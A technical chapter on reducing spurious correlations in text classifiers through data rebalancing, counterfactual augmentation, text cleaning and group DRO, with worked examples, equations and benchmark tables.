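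Before testing a cue by editing it, one has to work out whether the edit changes the correct label. For example, deleting the name of a religion from a hateful comment may make the comment no longer hateful, which would change the label a toxicity filter should give it. Replacing the name with that of another religion usually keeps the correct label the same. If the filter's prediction changes after the replacement, the filter is treating the two religions differently.

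## Rebalancing and extending the training data

The most direct remedy for a known harmful cue is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest one. In TextLen, this leaves 75 sentences per group, or 300 out of 1,500. Reweighting keeps all 1,500 and gives each minority sentence nine times the weight of a majority sentence. Both methods require a group label for every training example.

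### Why reweighting wears off

When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, group weights affect the early stages of training but not the max-margin solution at the end. Under logistic loss, an example with a large margin $m$ and a weight $c$ contributes a gradient roughly proportional to:

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln c)}$$

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. This reduction matters a great deal while margins are around 2 or 3. But training without regularisation keeps increasing the margins, and at a margin of 100, a difference of 2.2 barely affects the direction of the model's weights. Stopping early or penalising large model weights keeps the margins small, so reweighting can still work.

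Subsampling changes the max-margin solution and the number of examples a model has to memorise. In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, a model that follows the cue has to memorise 300 exceptions, while one that follows the core features has to memorise about 476. Subsampling reduces the dataset to four groups of 150, and the cue is wrong on half of these 600 examples. Following the cue therefore still leaves 300 exceptions, but following the core features leaves only about 95. Reweighting keeps all 3,000 examples, so following the cue still requires less memorisation.

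*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups by discarding data can lower worst-group error when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. This is because the boundary of a max-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme ones.

Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling on CelebA, where cutting every group to the number of blond men left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group test error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. On Waterbirds, subsampling kept 4.6% of the images. With subsampling, larger models did better on both datasets, for the worst group as well as on average.

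### What balancing achieves and costs

Later, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller difference between the two methods when both were tuned carefully. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, then chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which therefore needed group labels too. They also tested balancing by class, which needs no group labels for training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

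| Training method | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3% | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 72.0% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling by group | 71.8% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Reweighting by class | 67.5% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Subsampling by class | 51.2% | 79.9% | 82.4% |

Balancing by group helped on all three datasets, though on MultiNLI it added no more than two points. The two group methods, reweighting and subsampling, were about equally accurate, but reweighting depended on regularisation. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ruled out early stopping and strong weight penalties, average worst-group accuracy over all four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 1.5 for subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first, as it was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for reweighting.

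They also point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Their version of reweighting draws examples at random, with replacement, so that each batch contains the groups in equal proportions on average. In TextLen, one epoch of 1,500 draws would include about 43% of the majority sentences and over 99% of the minority ones, so a model stopped after one epoch has trained on only part of the majority groups. With more epochs it trains on the rest, but it also repeats each minority sentence about five times per epoch, which gives it more chances to memorise them.

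The main drawback of subsampling is that it discards examples that could have taught the model other things. Balancing the six MultiNLI groups leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples, or 4.4%. Most of the original examples contain no negation word, so subsampling discards a lot of ordinary training data to remove a cue that affects only a small share of it. In TextLen, the 300 remaining sentences may be enough to learn a rule about length, but a harder core attribute could need more.

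Balancing by class can even make the problem worse. LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding data to balance the classes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA, and they traced the difference to whether the small groups belong to the larger or the smaller class. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so balancing cuts the number of landbirds over water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 remain and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

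Repeating or upweighting examples from the smaller class made worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapse over long training runs, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the rare examples because they appeared so often in training. Their compromise is to discard only part of the larger class and then sample the two classes equally often. This did better than the other class-balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA. None of these methods would help with TextLen, whose classes are already the same size.

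### Adding counterexamples

An engineer can collect more minority examples instead of discarding majority ones. Balancing TextLen this way would take 1,200 new sentences. Adding 300 would lower the majority fraction from 90% to 75%, which would raise the best rule's accuracy on the minority groups from 64% to 79%. A training set ten times as large would need 3,000 new sentences for the same gain.

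The proportions of the groups may matter less when the core attribute fully determines the label. The study that ranked 37 text features tested this with Qwen3-1.7B by adding counterexamples, labelled by the weaker feature, to the training data for contests between two features. For the contest between Spanish code and English prose, the counterexamples would be Spanish prose and English code. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. A rule based on language gets every counterexample wrong, however rare they are, while a rule based on code fits all the data.

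Sometimes an engineer can obtain only one of the missing combinations. To test this case, the same researchers trained on three cells of the grid and held out the fourth. For example, if the intended feature is code, they could add Spanish prose labelled as prose and test on English code. Across all 663 pairs of features, this usually moved the model's answers on the fourth cell towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 units of log-odds. The model classified the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases.

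The third cell doesn't fully determine the rule, because a model that gives the label for code only to Spanish code also fits all three training cells but gets English code wrong. In the experiments, the method failed consistently when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 units, which corresponds to odds of over 300,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. When the unwanted feature was leetspeak, the extra cell made almost no difference.

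Naming the intended feature in the prompt requires no new examples. To make a model attend to the density of numbers, for instance, the researchers told it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, including most cases in which that feature had been losing. Some already strong features lost ground when named, perhaps because they had little room to improve. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked even for lying. (Inoculation prompting is a related method that names an unwanted behaviour during training.)

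Naming the feature in the prompt barely affected the probes. The instruction came before the passage, so the model could have used it while processing every word, but the activations for those words hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the prompt changes the model's answer without changing how it represents the passage. An engineer fine-tuning a model can therefore try a clearer instruction before improving the data, but one training a probe needs better data.

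### Edits that change the label

If minority examples are scarce, researchers can make them by editing existing texts. They often change a text just enough to change its correct label, leaving any cues in place. The results are called counterfactually augmented data. These edits differ from the counterfactual edits used to test a model, which remove a cue and keep the label.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. For NLI, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. A review took about five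 minutes to revise, and the whole project cost $10,778.

The method can weaken a cue that nobody has identified. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each tended to appear in both the positive and negative versions of a review. As a result, neither word predicted the label in the combined data.

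The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on only original reviews, or on the same number of reviews, half of them originals and half revised versions of those originals.

| Test data | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
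| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are the most informative because no worker edited those texts. The gains there suggest that BERT learned something more general than how to recognise the workers' revisions, but it lost 1.7 points on the original film reviews.

The results for NLI were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs improved performance on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. Edited pairs could also make a model less robust to challenge examples. Since editing a pair may take as long as writing a new one, the paper found no clear reason to collect edited pairs for training, though it describes them as valuable for testing.

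### Why the edits can disappoint

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes the mixed results to the parts of the text that workers leave unchanged. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza and a worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did, so the model learns to ignore it. It may then miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

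They show the effect in a linear model with two sets of core features and one set of spurious features. Let $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_s$ be the average values of these sets for one class, with the opposite values for the other class. If all features have equal noise, least-squares regression gives weights in these directions:

$$\text{no edits: } (\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_s) \qquad \text{all core features edited: } (\mu_1,\mu_2,0) \qquad \text{first set edited: } (\mu_1,0,0)$$

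Editing all the core features removes the cue and leaves the ideal model, but editing only some of them removes the unedited core features along with the cue. Joshi and He prove that this can be worse than making no edits. For example, suppose the core and spurious features carry equally strong signals, the noise variance is 1, and the edits cover a quarter of the core signal. When the cue no longer predicts the label, the average squared difference from the ideal model's output is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

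They found the same weakness in RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 NLI pairs, either all ordinary or made up of 700 originals plus an edited version of each, using one kind of edit. After training on edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But on edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. Including more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

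Edited data helped on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Above that size, the same amount of ordinary SNLI data worked better, probably because new ordinary examples kept adding variety while the workers repeated the same kinds of edit. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

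The edits can also strengthen a known cue. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. An engineer should therefore search again for suspicious words after adding edited examples.

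### Edits written by language models

Language models make it cheaper to produce many edits and to target a particular cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* first looks for common pairs of adjacent words that are closely tied to one label. In SNLI, for example, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions. GPT-5-mini then keeps the hypothesis and edits the premise so that a different label applies. In one case, it changed the premise so that two boys on a trampoline were indoors, which made "The boys are outside" a contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each edit, and the pipeline discards it unless both approve.

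Every suspicious phrase then appears equally often in original and edited examples, which have different labels. A model that reads only the hypothesis gives both versions the same answer, so it can't get both right. The paper uses this to define consistency, the percentage of pairs in which a model classifies both the original and the edited example correctly. The paper fine-tunes an ELECTRA-Small model, already trained on SNLI, in two ways.

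| Further training | Accuracy on original SNLI | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same data plus an equal amount of ordinary SNLI | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The ordinary examples, randomly resampled each epoch, preserved most of the original accuracy without reducing consistency. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy without them to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. A change in the label mix may have contributed, because the pipeline never creates neutral examples. Only a sixth of the edited examples and their originals combined are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI.

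The consistency test comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-5-mini's edits. Testing on HANS or on human edits would show how well the gain generalizes. Editing premises does address one fault that Joshi and He found, since it can't add new negation words to the hypotheses.

Other researchers have moved away from minimal edits to get more variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated reviews that resembled the originals but could differ from them more than minimal edits do. In some settings, these reviews worked better for sentiment classification than edits written by people.

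*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rebuilds the whole text. A language model first breaks the text into short subject-predicate-object statements. Words that most of several trained classifiers rely on to predict the label count as essential, and words that only a few rely on count as suspected cues. The language model then rewrites the statements containing essential words to fit a new label, keeps those containing suspected cues, and turns the result back into prose.

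Jin and colleagues tested BERT on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. For NLI, accuracy was 70.2% without extra data, 75.6% with an earlier automatic method called AutoCAD, and 75.8% with CoBA. For film reviews, the figures were 52.3%, 86.1% and 87.2%. The 52.3% is surprisingly low, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals, so the gain from extra data is more believable for NLI. CoBA's advantage over AutoCAD is small in both tasks.

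Jin and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the language model takes texts apart and rebuilds them, and they warn that the process can lose detail or create new spurious patterns. Voting among classifiers can also pick the wrong cues, because if every classifier relies on the same shortcut, the vote will mark it as essential. An engineer who already knows the cue can instead specify it and use a short program, like the patterns in *UNMASK*, to check that each rewritten text still contains it.

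### Cleaning the text

The engineer can delete cues that have no connection to the task. Removing the prefix from every TextLen sentence, for example, would recover the nine points of accuracy that BERT lost because of it. This requires no group labels and discards no examples. The same approach works for HTML tags, page headers, signatures and fixed opening sentences. The engineer should apply the same cleaning to new inputs after deployment, so that they look like the training data.

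Replacing a cue with a placeholder can preserve the shortcut. If dates appear only in one class and the engineer changes each one to "DATE", the placeholder predicts the label just as well as the dates did. Deleting the dates works better if the remaining sentences don't reveal where they were. Neither method suits negation words, because removing or replacing them can change the correct label.

Paraphrasing each training text with a language model can remove stray tokens without a list of what to delete, because the rewrite may drop tokens that aren't part of the text's meaning. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* tested this on models fine-tuned with LoRA, using data in which inserted tokens were tied to a class, and describes it as a partial defence that works against easy cases. A stray HTML tag is probably easy to lose in a rewrite, but a date or country name can look like part of the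 content, so a faithful paraphrase would keep it.

Paraphrasing can also create a new cue. If the engineer rewrites only the class that contains the stray tokens, the paraphrasing model's style will distinguish that class from the others. Every class should therefore go through the same model with the same prompt. Even then, a formal text may stay more formal than a casual one, so the engineer still needs to test whether the fine-tuned model relies on style.

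## Training for the worst group with group DRO

Group DRO adjusts each group's weight during training so that groups with a higher loss count for more, whereas reweighting sets the weights before training from group size alone. Earlier researchers had proposed group DRO for other kinds of distribution shift, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in large neural networks. Both methods need a group label for every training example.

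### The objective and the algorithm

Write $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on the whole training set at every step. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss each time, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve an equivalent problem:

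$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so both problems have the same solution. The algorithm starts with an initial model, initial weights and two step sizes, $\eta_q$ for the weights and $\eta_\theta$ for the model. It then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with all $m$ groups equally likely.
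2. Draw a training example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on the example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)))$.
4. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model, multiplying the gradient by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

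Suppose TextLen's four groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The algorithm draws a long sentence that begins with "Negative." and the model's loss on it is 2.0. Step 3 raises the weight of that sentence's group to $0.25 \times e^{0.2}$, or about 0.305. The weights now add up to 1.055, so step 4 sets this group's weight to about 0.289 and the other three to about 0.237 each.

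Drawing a group raises its weight whenever its loss is positive, even if the group is easy. With a loss of 0.1, the weight would have risen to 0.252. But the algorithm draws every group equally often, so in the long run only the differences between their losses affect the weights. If one group's loss stays 1 unit above another's for 50 draws each, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The model then learns mostly from that group until its loss falls and another group becomes the worst.

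If the weights never changed, this algorithm would be ordinary reweighting. Updating them adds less than 5% to the training time.

### What the guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minima where training could get stuck. After $T$ steps, the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-group loss by an expected amount of at most:

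$$2\sqrt{10}\; m\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2 G^2 + K^2 \ln m}{T}}$$

Here $R$, $G$ and $K$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Going from 4 groups to 16 takes more than 16 times as many steps for the same bound, although training may converge much faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

The guarantee can cover a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, but not a fully fine-tuned BERT, because BERT's loss is not convex. It also applies to the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps, whereas engineers usually keep the parameters from one point in training. When training draws repeatedly from a fixed dataset, the guarantee applies to the loss on that dataset, not on new examples. The evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks therefore comes from experiments.

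### Why BERT needs early stopping

How well group DRO worked depended heavily on the gap between the model's performance on training examples and on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the six MultiNLI groups for 3 epochs and, separately, for 20, by which point it fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
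|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, group DRO was less than a point better than ERM on the worst group. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. Step 3 of the algorithm then multiplies each weight by roughly $e^0$, or 1, and the gradient in step 5 almost vanishes.

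With early stopping, group DRO raised BERT's worst-group test accuracy by 11.7 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Worst-group training accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. The other 7 points came from a smaller drop between training and test accuracy, so BERT also generalized better on the hard groups.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) explains the failure theoretically, showing that in overparameterised linear models and very wide neural networks, a broad class of methods that includes reweighting and group DRO does no better than ERM. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower average training performance significantly. The early-stopped BERT meets that condition, since its average training accuracy under group DRO was 86.1%, compared with 99.3% after 20 epochs.

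A much stronger penalty on the squared weights also worked for the image models. The table compares worst-group test accuracy under the three kinds of training.

| Dataset and method | Standard training | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

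Regularisation made ERM worse. A model that can't fit everything has to give up accuracy somewhere, and ERM gives it up in the smallest groups because they contribute least to the average. Group DRO gives it up in the large groups instead. (Waterbirds is a partial exception to the main finding, since group DRO helped there even under standard training.)

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of the weight penalty on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping is therefore the better-supported choice for text. It also fits normal practice, since BERT's developers suggested fine-tuning for about three epochs.

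Group DRO also helps on CivilComments, where *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists a worst-group accuracy of 69.0% for group DRO and 58.6% for ERM. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 89.9% compared with 92.1% for ERM.

### Why fixed weights can fall short

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with reweighting, which they implemented by sampling every group equally often. They chose the best epoch for each method by worst-group validation accuracy. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with reweighting, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so reweighting may not be worse than ERM, but it was clearly worse than group DRO. On the image datasets, reweighting came much closer to group DRO, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA.

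They attribute the MultiNLI result to reweighting overemphasising the rarest group, entailed pairs with a negation word. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training examples, reweighting repeats each of these pairs about 23 times per epoch. Group DRO, as written above, also draws the groups equally often. But once the model has fitted a group, its loss on that group falls, and so does the group's weight relative to the others. This probably limits the damage from repetition.

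The two methods should differ most when some groups are harder than others. In TextLen, all four groups are equally hard for a rule with a cutoff of 20 words, so the ideal solution is the same for both methods. That rule is less accurate on the majority groups than the one ERM favours. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in models trained on an artificial dataset, where group DRO's gains for minority groups came with a drop in confidence, and even in accuracy, on majority groups.

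Choosing better fixed weights doesn't always solve the problem. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some set of weights has the group DRO solution among its best solutions. For non-convex losses, they gave a counterexample with two data points and a one-parameter model. The table shows a version of it, with zeros filled in to simplify the arithmetic.

| Parameter setting | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
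|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO chooses B because its worst loss is the lowest. If point 1 has a weight of $w$ and point 2 has a weight of $1-w$, the weighted loss is 0.6 for B, $1-w$ for A and $w$ for C. Either A or C always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights gives B the lowest weighted loss. With a convex loss this could not happen, because a setting halfway between A and C would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, which is lower than B's.

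Even when suitable weights exist, they depend on the group DRO solution, so finding them is no easier than running group DRO. Weights based on group size are only a guess at the suitable weights.

### Adjusting for small groups

A low training loss means less in a small group, because a model can overfit a few examples more easily than many. In the Waterbirds model with a strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

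$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant $C$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $C$ is 2, the adjustment adds $2/\sqrt{56}$, or about 0.27, to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land, and about 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. The same term would have no effect on training in ERM, where it only adds a constant to the average loss.

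On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting $C$ too high overcorrects. At $C = 4$, the model did better on the small Waterbirds groups but worse on the large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues didn't test the adjustment on MultiNLI, where the smallest group has 1,521 examples. With $C$ at 2, the adjustment would add 0.05 to that group's loss, compared with 0.23 for a TextLen minority group of 75 sentences. The adjustment is therefore most worth trying on small fine-tuning sets, where some groups have only dozens of examples.

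### Which groups to define

Group DRO usually uses one group for every combination of label and cue. It can help even when the chosen cue is only related to the real one. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups when combined with the label. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

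Groups that mix several combinations of label and cue are a more serious problem. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a label and a cue that are each 0 or 1 and should be unrelated. The training data form two equally large groups:

| Share of examples with label 1 | Cue is 0 | Cue is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
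| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

Across both groups, the cue matches the label 75% of the time for each value of the cue. Suppose both values are equally common within each group. If group 2 gets all the weight, a cue of 1 is uninformative, but a cue of 0 always matches the label. If group 1 gets all the weight, the reverse is true. The two match rates add up to 150% under any weighting, but both would have to be 50% for the cue to be uninformative. Group DRO can't remove the correlation because it can only change the weights of whole groups.

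Zhou, Ma and colleagues' solution, group-conditional DRO, also adjusts the weights of individual examples within each group. It was more robust than ERM and group DRO on NLI, toxicity detection and face images, with groups formed in several ways. An engineer who knows the cue can avoid the problem by splitting mixed groups further. If comments were grouped only by website, for example, toxic and harmless comments about the same religion would be in the same group, and the engineer could separate them.

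### When to stop and which settings to use

Average accuracy is a poor criterion for deciding when to stop training. On MultiNLI, it differed by less than a point between 3 and 20 epochs of group DRO, while worst-group accuracy differed by more than 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Using a fixed number of epochs is risky because the right number varies with the method and the cue. Tu and colleagues found that, under ERM, BERT kept improving on high-overlap minority examples until about the tenth epoch.

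The validation set needs enough examples of the rarest groups. Sagawa and colleagues reserved 20% of their MultiNLI data for validation, which gives roughly 800 neutral examples with a negation word. An accuracy of 77.7% on those examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The development set that *UNMASK* uses has 87 such examples, which would be too few for choosing among many epochs and settings because the best score would partly reflect luck. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made the validation set more balanced than the training set, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier on a skewed one.

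For BERT, they used a batch size of 32, dropout, and a learning rate that started at 0.00002 and fell steadily. More recently, *Not Safe for All* (2026) studied how safety filters treat English dialects. It used group DRO to train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 12 groups for 3 epochs, with a group step size of 0.01 and no size adjustment.

Each batch had 16 examples, sampled so that every group appeared equally often on average. At that size, a given group is missing from about a quarter of the batches, and when it does appear, its measured loss usually comes from only one or two examples. The study therefore tracked a moving average of each group's loss. Engineers with many groups and small batches would benefit from doing the same or using larger batches.

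Another option is to keep the group weights equal for the first few epochs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this for image classifiers because, early in training, group DRO is very sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples.

### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels are a serious problem for group DRO because they keep a group's loss high however well the model has learned the task. If 20% of a group's labels are flipped at random in a two-class task, no model can get its average cross-entropy on that group below about 0.50 nats without memorising the errors. A correctly labelled group can have a loss near zero, so the mislabelled group stays the worst group and keeps gaining weight.

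*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups, group DRO trained only on that group and neglected the small one it was meant to protect. Their alternative avoided this failure by setting the weights partly according to how training on one group affects the others.

Errors spread evenly over the data can be just as harmful, because they move examples between groups. Suppose 10% of TextLen's labels are wrong and the engineer forms the groups from those labels. About 68 short sentences with the prefix "Negative." would then be labelled "long" and join a minority group with only about 68 correctly labelled sentences left. Half of that group would be mislabelled, and training on that half would push the model toward the opposite of the intended rule.

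In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, randomly flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 72.9%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 52.2%. The paper's method, POTER, reached 85.3% with 30% of labels flipped. POTER sets weights without using the loss, and gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of correctly labelled minority examples of the same class in a validation set.

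Those experiments with added label errors used only images. For text, *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) flipped labels in MultiNLI and found that its method, which infers the groups itself, kept a higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO. An engineer should check the labels in the smallest groups by hand before running group DRO. In TextLen, that would mean reading only 150 sentences.

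### Allowing for shifts within a group

Group DRO prepares a model for changes in how common each group is, but assumes that the examples within each group will remain similar to those in training. This assumption is weakest for minority groups, where a few dozen training examples may not represent what the model will encounter in deployment. Several recent methods therefore enlarge the ambiguity set, which is the set of possible test distributions considered during training.

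Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let every example move a little in the model's feature space. Let $z(x)$ be the vector that the network passes to its last layer. The new objective is:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; (z', y))\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

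The algorithm needs one extra step. Before updating the group's weight, it moves the example's vector by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that increases the loss, then uses the moved vector for the remaining steps. The limit $\epsilon_g$ is larger for smaller groups. In Waterbirds, it is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the minority group between training and test. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training set, but all of them did in the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% with the new method and 59.8% with group DRO. On the original CelebA test set, the difference was only about one point (90.4% against 89.3%). On Waterbirds, where the minority group changed from waterfowl to seabirds, the new method scored 93.7% and group DRO 91.7%.

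The value of $\epsilon$ has to be chosen using the training data, since the future shift is unknown. Jo and colleagues ordered the examples in each group by similarity, held out the fifth at one end or the other for validation, and chose the value that worked best on the held-out minority examples. They left text for future work because shifts within a group are harder to label in text. An engineer could create a simple within-group shift in MultiNLI by training on neutral hypotheses with "no" and testing on those with "never".

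*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar three-step algorithm that changes the inputs themselves. The paper tests it on financial data. The algorithm would need adapting for text, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a number can.

Of these extensions, the one with a published text result is LV-Group, from Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. It allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test data to be arbitrary examples from a region $\Xi_0$ that contains most of the training data. Training then minimises a mixture of the worst-group loss and the highest loss on any single example in that region:

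$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell \mid \Xi_0] + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\, \in\, \Xi_0} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

Chen and colleagues tested it on CivilComments, averaging over 20 runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| LV-Group | 82.8% | 51.6% |

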